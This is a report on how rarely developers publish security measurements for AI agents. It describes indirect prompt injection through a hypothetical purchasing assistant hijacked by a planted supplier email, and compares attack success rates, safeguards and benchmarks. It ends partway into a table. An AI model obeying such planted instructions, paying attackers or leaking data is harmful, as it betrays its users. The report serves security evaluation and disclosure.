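# Missing Security Metrics in Published Agentic AI Systems

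## What is an agentic AI system, and what is a security metric?

An agentic AI system, or agent, is a language model connected to tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out multi-step tasks and change things in the world. A chatbot can explain an invoice, while an agent can also open it, compare it with the contract and set up the payment. Companies sell agents for office work, programming and web browsing, and research groups describe new ones in papers. A security metric is a measurement, made by a stated method, of how well an agent withstands deliberate attack. Many agents are released to the public without one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that most developers share little information about safety or evaluation.

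Definitions of "agent" vary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, defines agents by their components. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Staufer and colleagues instead used behaviour to decide which systems to include in their index. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal, have write access to a computer and handle vague instructions. In practice, that meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance.

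The list of parts is the more useful definition for security, because different organisations often supply the parts. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI is the model provider, HubSpot is the developer, and the business that uses Breeze is the deployer. Anthropic, by contrast, both trains the Claude models and builds agents on them.

### How an agent works

A hypothetical AI purchasing assistant at a manufacturing firm reads supplier emails, looks up contracts in the firm's files and can prepare payments, which someone in accounts then releases. An employee asks it to go through the week's supplier emails and prepare payments for the invoices that are due.

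The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, combines that request with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, and sends everything to the model as a single text. The model returns a tool call, here a request to open the mailbox. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the emails to the text and calls the model again. If the model then returns a request to look up a contract, the scaffold fetches the contract and adds that too. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on turns or cost.

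The model only produces text. The scaffold turns some of that text into actions on the mailbox or the payment system, using whatever permissions the deployer has granted. Each new output depends on all the text accumulated so far, some of which outsiders wrote.

### Why reading outside content is a security problem

An agent is supposed to treat a supplier's email as data, and the employee's request and the developer's instructions as commands. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post of January 2025, points out that current agents generally have to combine the two in one input. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, explains that this process has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. In its example,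 a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it, and the system may do so.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent carries them out. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. The paper argues that when a model processes material retrieved from outside, it is doing something comparable to running a stranger's code.

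An attacker could target the purchasing assistant by sending an email that resembles ordinary supplier correspondence but contains instructions for the agent. When the employee makes the usual Monday request, the assistant reads the email, treats the planted instructions as part of its job, and prepares a payment to an account the attacker controls or sends the firm's contract prices to an outside address. The employee did nothing wrong and may see a tidy summary of completed work. The person in accounts can still stop the payment by noticing one bad entry in a batch of good ones, but no one checks before the assistant sends out the contract prices.

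The potential harm depends on which tools the model can call. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to all of them. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into acting on the outsider's behalf. He also cites a rule from an online discussion among developers that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to prepare payments, because the stranger would not be allowed to. The rule is sound, but it would stop the purchasing assistant from doing much of its intended work.

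Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by using a query format that never treats input as a command. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for prompt injection, only ways to lower its likelihood and impact. If he is right, every agent that reads outside content while holding useful permissions will still carry some risk, and anyone deploying one needs to measure how large that risk is.

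### Security and safety

Developers often publish such numbers under the heading of safety, a broader and looser term. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent, using safety for unintentional harm and security for harm from deliberate attack or other malicious exploitation. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define both terms inconsistently. Its own definition of safety includes ethics, fairness and alignment with human values.

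If the purchasing assistant prepares a payment ten times too large because it misread a decimal point, that is a safety failure, but if it prepares the same payment because someone planted an instruction in an email, that is a security failure. A dishonest employee telling the assistant to forge an invoice doesn't fit neatly into either category. The harm is deliberate, but the offender is the user, and the test is whether the agent refuses.

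A system card is a developer's published account of a model or agent and its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 has a chapter called "Agentic safety", which covers both refusal of malicious requests and resistance to prompt injection. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of a set of harmful computer-use tasks. That figure does not measure resistance to prompt injection, such as text planted in a supplier's email, because Anthropic tested that separately.

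Definitions of a security risk also differ. CAISI includes cases where a model's own misdirected behaviour threatens confidentiality or integrity without any attack. For measurement, the narrow sense of security as resistance to deliberate attack is more practical. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark for prompt injection, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that when tests mix injection with broader harms, a failure cannot be traced to the channel that caused it. A deployer needs to know the channel to decide, for example, whether to disconnect the agent's mailbox. Besides injection, the narrow sense covers poisoned training data, deliberately planted backdoors and ordinary break-ins through faulty software.

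### Testing the model and testing the agent

A model provider can test a model in a bare scaffold and publish the result, but the manufacturing firm is buying that model with a particular scaffold, tools, permissions and safeguards (such as filters on incoming content and checks on outgoing actions).

A model's security results are incomplete evidence about an agent built on it, because attack success can also depend on the scaffold. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 120 attack cases on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scaffolds. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases on OpenClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot. For attacks arriving by email, the route by which the purchasing assistant is vulnerable, the rates were 45.0% and 62.5%. Each scaffold had only about forty email cases, so that gap could shrink in a larger test. The choice of model mattered more, with success rates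 ranging from 40.0% to 75.0% across five models on OpenClaw.

Nguyen and colleagues found a bigger difference with a different method. They took attacks that had worked in a simple test scaffold and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack fixed. Only 102 of 456 (about 22%) worked again. Some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs, since they replayed only attacks that had already succeeded once. Even so, the result gives little reason to assume that a rate measured in one scaffold applies to another. The researchers recommend reporting the task, scaffold and resource limits alongside the model's name.

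Safeguards can affect the attack success rate more than either. In Anthropic's browser tests, professional attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the older model Claude Opus 4.8 with no safeguards. With "auto mode", which pairs a filter on incoming content with a check on outgoing actions, the rate was 0.08%. Both tests ran in the scaffold of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. But Anthropic notes that Cowork never runs without safeguards, and that it left the filter-only configuration out of this comparison. Neither rate therefore applies to customers who use Cowork without auto mode.

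Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers may be falsely reassured by documents that cover only the model. The risk is greatest when the developer and the model provider are different companies, because the provider has never seen the finished agent and the developer can cite the provider's tests.

### The four parts of a security metric

A usable security metric specifies the system tested, the attacker assumed, the outcome counted and the number of trials. Suppose the purchasing assistant's developer reported running 500 trials of the current version with all safeguards on. The attacker was an outsider who could send email but did not know the assistant's instructions, and in six trials the attacker got the assistant to prepare a payment to a wrong account. A buyer could learn something from this report even if they disagreed with every choice the developer made in designing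 the test.

A real result from Anthropic has the same form. The system was Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, in coding environments, without extra safeguards. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks. It had refined them against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. The outcome was a successful injection, and the trials were 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Readers need the number of attempts to understand how both figures can describe the same test.

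Changing any one part can change the result a great deal. In experiments on agents built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model, CAISI replaced the strongest stock attack with one developed against that model, and the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. Although the model is long out of date, the choice of attack still matters. In a further test on five malicious tasks, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so the average combined outcomes that no deployer would weigh equally.

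It can be hard to agree even on whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same runs twice, once with a language model that judged whether the injected text had influenced the agent's actions and once with automatic checks for traces such as altered credentials. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the judge counted 12.6% of attacks as successful and the checks counted 19.6%. For the purchasing assistant, a developer would have to decide whether a wrong payment counts when the assistant prepares it or only when the money is sent.

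Several common kinds of document lack these parts. A policy statement, such as a claim that a company tests its products rigorously before release, contains no quantity. A list of safeguards identifies the defences but not how often they fail. A compliance certification such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 is an outside attestation that an organisation follows stated controls. It may help the buyer judge whether a vendor's staff can read the manufacturer's contracts, but a fully certified vendor can still sell an agent that acts on planted text. HubSpot Breeze is an example of a product with several kinds of assurance but no metric. Staufer and colleagues found compliance certifications, a named protective layer around the model and a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in), but no published method or results for that test.

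### Who gets to see a result

A developer that has measured its agent's security can publish the result, share it in confidence, or withhold it from everyone outside the company. It might share the result with customers, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, or with a regulator or auditor. It can also treat parts of one test differently, for example by publishing a success rate but showing the attacks themselves only to an auditor. In January 2026, CAISI asked the industry which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public, and how the parties could keep sensitive disclosures secure.

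Outsiders can see only whether a developer has published results. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers. They record "None found" where they found nothing public, and reserve "None" for confirmed absence. A "None found" for the purchasing assistant could mean that its developer shares results privately with every serious customer, that it is withholding bad results, or that nobody ever ran a test.

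"Published" has a different sense when it describes a system. It means that a developer has released or sold the system, or described it in a research paper, whatever the developer has disclosed about its security. The term covers both commercial products and research agents. The 2025 index covers only publicly available, general-purpose products that work with little set-up, whereas its 2024 predecessor also included agents from academic groups. Research agents have no procurement department asking about their security, and often no customers, so the paper is the natural place to report a security result. Anyone who later builds a product on the code starts without any security results the paper left out.

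## How many developers publish security results?

Very few developers publish security results, although the available surveys don't give an exact figure. The best evidence comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, for which Staufer and colleagues searched public sources for information on 30 agents. They found agent-specific system cards for four of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The 30 agents on the index's website come from 22 developers, so the researchers found no such card for the other 19 developers. Three in 22 is only a rough estimate of how many publish security results, because a system card covers more than security and a developer can publish a security result without one.

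### How the researchers compiled the Index

Staufer's team started from 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to be agentic, publicly available, and important by some measure, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat applications with tools, five agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 enterprise products for automating business work.

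Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, using websites, documentation, demos, papers and governance documents. They recorded information as of 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents themselves. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The team sent each company its draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. 23% of companies replied, and the team received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents.

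Most of the blanks therefore come from a search whose results the developer never confirmed. But the search was careful, and developers had a chance to point out anything it missed. A buyer looking for the same information probably wouldn't find it either.

### What the Index found

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and impact, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues report that more than half of these, 135, had no public information, though a chart in the same paper gives 133. Across all 1,350 entries, they found no information for 227. If the safety total and the overall total follow the same rule, only about 8% of the entries outside the safety group had no public information.

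The paper gives separate counts for seven of the eight safety fields. In the table below, sandboxing means running an agent in an isolated environment, and a bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report flaws.

| Field | Agents with public information (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | 21 |
| Bug bounty or other route for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Third-party testing | 7 |
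| Internal safety results | 5 |
| Known incidents or reported concerns | 5 |

Developers describe their defences far more often than they report how well those defences work. Half of the agents are covered by a published safety framework, and 25 have at least one documented compliance standard, but developers have published internal safety results for only five.

In the University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer argues that developers are much more open about capabilities than about safety, and calls this "a weaker form of safety washing". The counts only partly support this claim. Nine of the 30 agents have published capability benchmarks and five have published internal safety results, but that leaves 21 with no published capability score. Most developers freely share descriptions of their products. Some of the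 missing security results may reflect a wider habit of publishing no measurements at all.

Enterprise agents had 67 of 104 safety entries blank (64%), compared with 25 of 40 (63%) for browser agents and 41 of 96 (43%) for chat agents. The paper's chart caption swaps the enterprise and browser labels, and the University of Cambridge repeated the error when it named browser agents as the worst group. The caption must be wrong because five browser agents with eight fields each have only 40 entries. The two rates are so close that the error matters little except for the ranking.

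Chat agents' better record on publishing security results may depend more on who makes them than on the type of product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make seven of the 12 chat agents, but only one of the five browser agents and two of the 13 enterprise agents. These companies train their own models and already publish system cards for them, a practice they can extend to agents. Companies that build workflow software on someone else's model have no such existing practice.

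Greater autonomy does not reliably bring more disclosure. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents operate at "frontier levels of autonomy", but developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them, the same four that have system cards.

### Perplexity Comet

Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity, is highly autonomous, but Perplexity discloses very little about it. Staufer and colleagues place Comet at levels four to five on a five-level autonomy scale, which runs from level one, where the user directs every step, to level five, where the user can only watch. Once the user sends a request, Comet works on its own and the user can't easily intervene before it finishes, whereas ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout.

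The researchers found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, no third-party testing and no benchmark results. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection in browser agents, but no evaluation method or results for Comet itself.

Some evidence came from outside security researchers instead. During 2025, they found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet, including one that let a web page's content act as commands. *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, a trade press article in PPC Land, describes another. Researchers at the security company LayerX told Perplexity in August 2025 that a single malicious link could extract a user's emails and calendar data. By their account, Perplexity replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable". Such findings show that an attack can work, but they don't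 include a success rate, and a buyer can't tell from them how the current version would perform.

The AI Agent Index's online entry for Comet includes slightly more safety information than the paper does. It lists safeguards against prompt injection and mentions some safety testing, but still records "None found" for sandboxing. The entry describes Comet as of December 2025, so it doesn't cover anything Perplexity has published since.

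### How far to trust the counts

An agent with a blank entry may still have been tested, and the total of 135 blanks is a poor measure of secrecy. One of the eight fields records known incidents, where a blank may mean that nothing has gone wrong, and another records capability benchmarks. The total also doesn't match the table, because subtracting each number there from 30 gives 136 blanks in seven fields, more than the paper reports for all eight. Presumably the annotators sometimes wrote a note in a field without finding a result, as they seem to have done for Comet's safety testing. The counts for single fields are more useful than the total, especially the count of five agents with internal safety results.

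Even those counts are soft at the edges:

- **Third-party testing.** Staufer and colleagues report no information for 23 agents, which leaves seven, but they name only three with documented testing: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Some of the other four may be cases like HubSpot Breeze, where the developer names a penetration test without giving its results.
- **System cards.** The paper's main count is four, but its case study of ChatGPT Agent says only two systems have a dedicated card. Claude Code may explain part of the difference, because its entry cites a section of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the underlying model.
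- **Incidents.** The five agents named are Gemini Enterprise, Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon and Comet. Yet the entry for Claude Code, which the paper prints in full, lists an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign under the same heading, so the count should be at least six.

Most agents have no system card of their own, whether the number that do is two or four. Because the count is uncertain, small differences between these numbers, or between types of agent, are weak evidence.

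A bigger difficulty is that the fields cover safety as a whole. OpenAI's evaluation of ChatGPT Agent, for example, covers hallucinations and fairness as well as jailbreaks, and only some of that concerns deliberate attack. Staufer and colleagues give no separate count for security. Anyone can browse or download all 45 fields for all 30 agents on the AI Agent Index website, so a reader could produce that count by reading each entry and judging whether it contains a measured result against an attacker.

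The published counts give only a loose range for the number of agents with published security results. Five agents have internal safety results listed, and seven have third-party testing listed. If the annotators filed every security result in one of these two fields, at most 12 agents could have one, and only if no agent appears in both fields. The true number is probably well below 12, because the same few companies dominate both groups. It is at least one, since the Claude Code entry cites a Gray Swan test of how the model withstands attacks when using tools.

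The choice of agents also limits the findings. The Index leaves out products built for one field, such as legal analysis or coding alone, so the purchasing assistant from the previous section would not qualify. It also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, and it favours large or well-known developers. Smaller developers might publish less because they have fewer staff to run tests, or more because they need to win customers' trust, but the Index doesn't have the data to tell which.

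### Earlier and later counts

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), documented 67 agents available at the end of 2024. It found public safety policies for 13, internal safety evaluations for five and external evaluations for six. Most of the systems with formal, published safety tests came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

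The two editions are too different to be read as a trend. The share of agents with internal safety results rose from about 7% to 17%, but the number of such agents was five in both editions, out of a smaller total in the second. The first edition included academic projects and many specialised coding agents, while the second kept only prominent, general-purpose products. The questions also changed, and only nine fields carried over unaltered, according to the AI Agent Index. In both editions, published testing is rare and comes mainly from the same companies.

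Casper and colleagues chose not to score developers, partly because they worried that companies would game a scorecard with perfunctory disclosures. Any count of developers that publish security results could be gamed the same way. A developer could fill an empty field with one sentence about testing and look more open without telling buyers how often attacks succeed.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies that train models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps in disclosure concern training data, computing resources and effects after release, so the drop is weak evidence about security testing or agents.

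The 2025 edition was still the current one on the AI Agent Index website in June 2026, and no comparable later count seems to have appeared. By December 2026 its figures are almost a year old, and 24 of the 30 agents had launched or received a major update in the two years before the cutoff. Some developers have published more since the cutoff, including Anthropic, whose system card for Claude Opus 5 reports prompt injection tests. It is unknown whether any of the 19 developers without a system card have published one since.

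### Research papers

There is less evidence about agents from academic groups. These groups built 18 of the 67 systems in the first Index and were unusually open with their code, releasing it for 16 of them. But since most of the published safety testing came from large companies, few of the academic systems can have had any.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers, 86 of which deal with threats to agents. Of those, 66 give an attack success rate or an equivalent as their main result. Only 19 of the 66 also report utility under the same attack, meaning how much legitimate work the agent still gets done. Only 14 papers report how much computing or time the attack takes.

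Leaving out utility is a serious omission. If the purchasing assistant stopped opening emails, its attack success rate would be zero, but it would also prepare no payments. The success rate alone can't distinguish that assistant from one that reads every email and ignores the planted instructions.

Papers that report utility don't all use it for the same purpose. Shahriar and colleagues give two examples. AgentPoison, an attack on an agent's stored knowledge, lowered normal performance by less than 1%, which suggests that a user would be unlikely to notice the attack. Attacks in the test set RAS-Eval cut task completion by about 37%, and in this case the figure measures damage.

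Success rates are not uniform either. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents, attacks diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in only 16.7%. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could misjudge the danger by a factor of five. Shahriar's team also found two studies that coincidentally report the same average success rate, 84.30%. One tested a mixture of attacks across 13 models, and the other tested a single kind of hijacking in three areas of application.

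Researchers rarely use the same benchmarks. The threat papers use 124 different benchmarks or datasets, and 93 of them appear in only one paper. Coverage is also uneven. Of the 25 papers that mainly measure weaknesses, 14 test attacks that arrive through tool responses, one tests attacks on an agent's long-term memory, and none tests messages between agents. Research groups therefore had few standard tests for checking an agent's memory.

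These figures cover researchers who set out to study attacks, so unsurprisingly most of them measured attack success. The figures can't show how often a paper introducing a new agent for chemistry or medicine includes a security test. Someone would have to check the papers that introduce such agents to find out.

*Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni et al., 2026) reviews 43 studies of agents built on language models, found in searches through December 2025. It sorts their outcomes into engagement, process efficiency, diagnostic or prognostic accuracy, clinical results, and safety or usability. Resistance to attack is not among the categories, so the review can't show how many of the studies tested it. Safety outcomes of any sort were rare, and most evaluations took place in simulations or laboratories.

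Some of the medical agents have protections, but the ones the review describes guard against mistakes rather than attacks. MEDIC, a system that standardises directions for taking medicines, halts a suggestion when its details conflict. A chatbot for pilgrims on the Hajj uses a second agent to check medical information against a fact-checking dataset. Either protection might stop an attack, but an attacker would look for false information that passes the check, and an ordinary accuracy test doesn't include such attempts.

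The question matters for these systems because nearly all of them retrieve outside documents to support their answers. Shahriar and colleagues found 17 papers on attacks against agents through retrieved documents. A medical agent's exposure depends on who can add to the material it reads. Outsiders have little opportunity to add to a closed library of clinical guidelines, but an agent that searches the web or reads messages from patients is about as exposed as the purchasing assistant.

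Neither review records how many newly introduced agents went through a security test, and there may be no published count for any applied field. Producing one for medicine would not take long, because the list of 43 studies already exists and a reader would need to add just one column for security testing.

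## What do the published results contain, and can they be compared?

Most published security results are attack success rates for prompt injection, and readers can rarely rank one company's figures against another's. Even the figures for a single model can differ enormously when the tests change. The 0.56% rate given earlier for Claude Opus 5 in coding environments comes from Anthropic's July 2026 system card. Anthropic's September system card for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, reported coding rates of 2.68% and 90.93% for the same Opus 5 after the tests had changed.

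### What Anthropic tests

Anthropic reports results separately for each surface, meaning each setting where an agent encounters untrusted content, such as a browser or a code repository. VentureBeat, a technology news site, singled out the card for Claude Opus 4.8 because other developers' cards lacked this breakdown.

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, and Fable is the publicly available version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Their system card has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the topics of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

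The September card for Fable 5.1 covers four tests:

- Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, a fixed set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 1.0%.
- Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded in 9.26% of them.
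- Shade also made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios and succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts (0.07%).
- Anthropic tested attacks by professional testers in 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without injection safeguards, and in none with auto mode, the filter and action check described earlier.

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it presents the Shade tests as adaptive. The coding test is only partly adaptive, because Shade refined its attacks against earlier Claude models and Gray Swan then ran the test unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic also called its browser test adaptive in July, but in September it dropped the word and explained that the attacks came from testing Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. An attacker who could study Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more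 often.

The Shade attacker also has advantages that most real attackers lack. It practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. The published rates could therefore be too low or too high for any particular deployment.

A model's results on one surface are a poor guide to its results on another. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In the July tests, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 0.82% in computer use, but in 29.7% in the browser without safeguards. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, was 0.93% in the same browser test. With auto mode on, no browser attack on either model succeeded.

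The safeguard setting is therefore essential to any browser figure. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a 0% attack success rate across 129 scenarios, which Anthropic measured with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 and at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

### Why Opus 5 has three coding rates

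Between July and September, Anthropic began requiring outside testers to keep on its blocking classifiers, which look for misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead of the newer one. In the September coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 that received a valid response.

Opus 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 probably explains most of the rise in its hijacking rate from 0.56% to 2.68%. Opus 4.8 is much easier to hijack, with a rate of 7.03% in July's coding test. Sonnet 5 never fell back to Opus 4.8, and its rate with extended thinking was about 0.3% in both cards.

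The effect was stronger for Fable 5.1, because Opus 4.8 answered 95% of its requests in that test. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published 9.26% is almost entirely a result for Opus 4.8. It is still relevant to people who use Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, because Opus 4.8 may answer their requests too, but it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 resists injection. A filter meant to prevent a different kind of harm had increased exposure to injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

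On the IPI benchmark, the fallback made no visible difference to how often attacks succeeded. They succeeded once in 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four times in 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered. This may be because Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, so its attacks may work particularly well against Opus 4.8.

The 90.93% rate comes from a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Its success rate fell to 18.21% with probes, Anthropic's name for its filters on incoming content. Anthropic regards this evaluation as a stress test that gives the attacker far more help than it expects in practice, but plans to make it the main coding benchmark.

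The newer, stronger version of Shade also reversed the order of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Without probes, the older version's attack success rate was 2.68% against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, while the newer version's was 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the newer test again came through Opus 4.8.

Ordinary mistakes can also affect results. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the model reason before acting. In the corrected computer use test, the result for Opus 5 without thinking was 3.57%, compared with 0.39% in July. Anthropic had published enough detail about its settings for readers to see which results the correction affected.

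### The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark

The IPI benchmark is the closest these documents come to a common test for models from different companies. It builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*. The paper lists authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, but none from Google, whose models the benchmark also covers.

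The version of the benchmark in Anthropic's July card has 28 scenarios. Participants looked for hidden instructions that would make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. With duplicates removed, the benchmark includes 1,130 attacks that each worked on several of the models participants had attacked.

Choosing attacks this way lets a tester run the same texts against every new model without recruiting attackers again. It also means the benchmark measures resistance to widely effective attacks, so a model could do well and still have a weakness of its own that nobody has looked for.

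The July results give the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a set number of attempts. For Opus 5, it was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three GPT-5.6 models, it was 3.1% after one and 20.0% after 15. A single attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. The two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, reached 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%.

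Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and its own model came first. Anthropic tested Claude models without added safeguards and other companies' models through their public endpoints, the connections that paying developers use. Those endpoints may include safeguards. If they do, the comparison favours the other companies, and the gap between the models without safeguards is larger than the results suggest.

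Other features could favour Anthropic. Models that took part in the competition tend to do worse because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic acknowledged this for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and marked that model's result as not directly comparable. Anthropic's models could also benefit from familiarity with the test. Anthropic states that its models never see the browser environments during training, but it does not say the same in its description of the IPI benchmark.

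The September version dealt with some of these problems. Gray Swan ran it, and Anthropic reported results only for models that had not been targets in the competitions. The Claude models still did best. The strongest model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Claude's lead held in a larger test run by an outside company, so Anthropic's role as tester is unlikely to explain all of it.

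But the size of that lead was much less stable. In July, Opus 5's rate was about one-eighth of the best competitor's, and in September it was about half. This was partly because a stronger competitor had arrived, but the same Claude model's rate within 15 attempts also rose from 2.0% to 4.8% when the benchmark was run with more scenarios, more attacks and the blocking classifiers on.

Here too, the overall rate of 1.0% averages over differences between surfaces. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The purchasing assistant reads email and contracts through tools, so the tool-use rate is the most relevant to it, and the overall rate overstates this risk.

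### How OpenAI and Google report results

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports Sol's scores on two tests, where higher is better. Sol scores 1.000 against attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a mailbox, and 0.910 against stronger attacks of the same type on search and function calls. OpenAI describes both as tests against known attacks, so they are static. It doesn't state how many scenarios or attacks the tests contain, how many attempts each attack gets, or whether safeguards were on.

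Sol's score of 0.910 in OpenAI's own test presumably means that the model resisted 91% of the attacks, which would put the attack success rate at 9%. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The rates probably differ because the two tests use attacks of different difficulty.

The tests rank OpenAI's models differently. Terra did better than Sol on search and function calls, scoring 0.946 to Sol's 0.910, but worse on the IPI benchmark. Both rankings could be right, because the scenarios and attacks differ, but a developer choosing between the two models would reach opposite conclusions depending on which document they read.

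In August 2026, OpenAI added another test to the card, using GPT-Red, a model it trained to find new attacks by playing against other models. The attacker controls only one message in each attempt. The test measures attack success rate, so lower is better, whereas higher is better on the other measure in the same section.

OpenAI updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT the same month but kept the July versions in its coding agent, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work, so two models share the name GPT-5.6 Sol. In the card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August version of Sol again scores 1.000 on the connector test. OpenAI mentions the harder search and function-calling attacks in the text but leaves them out of the results table. OpenAI describes Luna as on par with earlier models but gives no score.

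A score of 1.000 against known attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI added that caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. It concerns alignment tests there, but it applies equally to attack scores.

Google's November 2025 launch announcement for Gemini 3 used a third form, describing the model as more resistant to prompt injection without giving a rate. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what the large developers had disclosed and listed the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers for Google. Naming the testers adds some assurance, but a buyer can't work out a success rate from the names. The IPI rates for Gemini models and Meta's Muse Spark come from Anthropic's cards.

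### Why the three forms cannot be ranked together

Anthropic also makes relative claims. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, it describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. The table shows that claim alongside the other two forms.

| Form of result | Example | Source | Better when | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
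| Rate within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5, 2.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% | Anthropic | Lower | Whether GPT-5.6 Sol had safeguards on |
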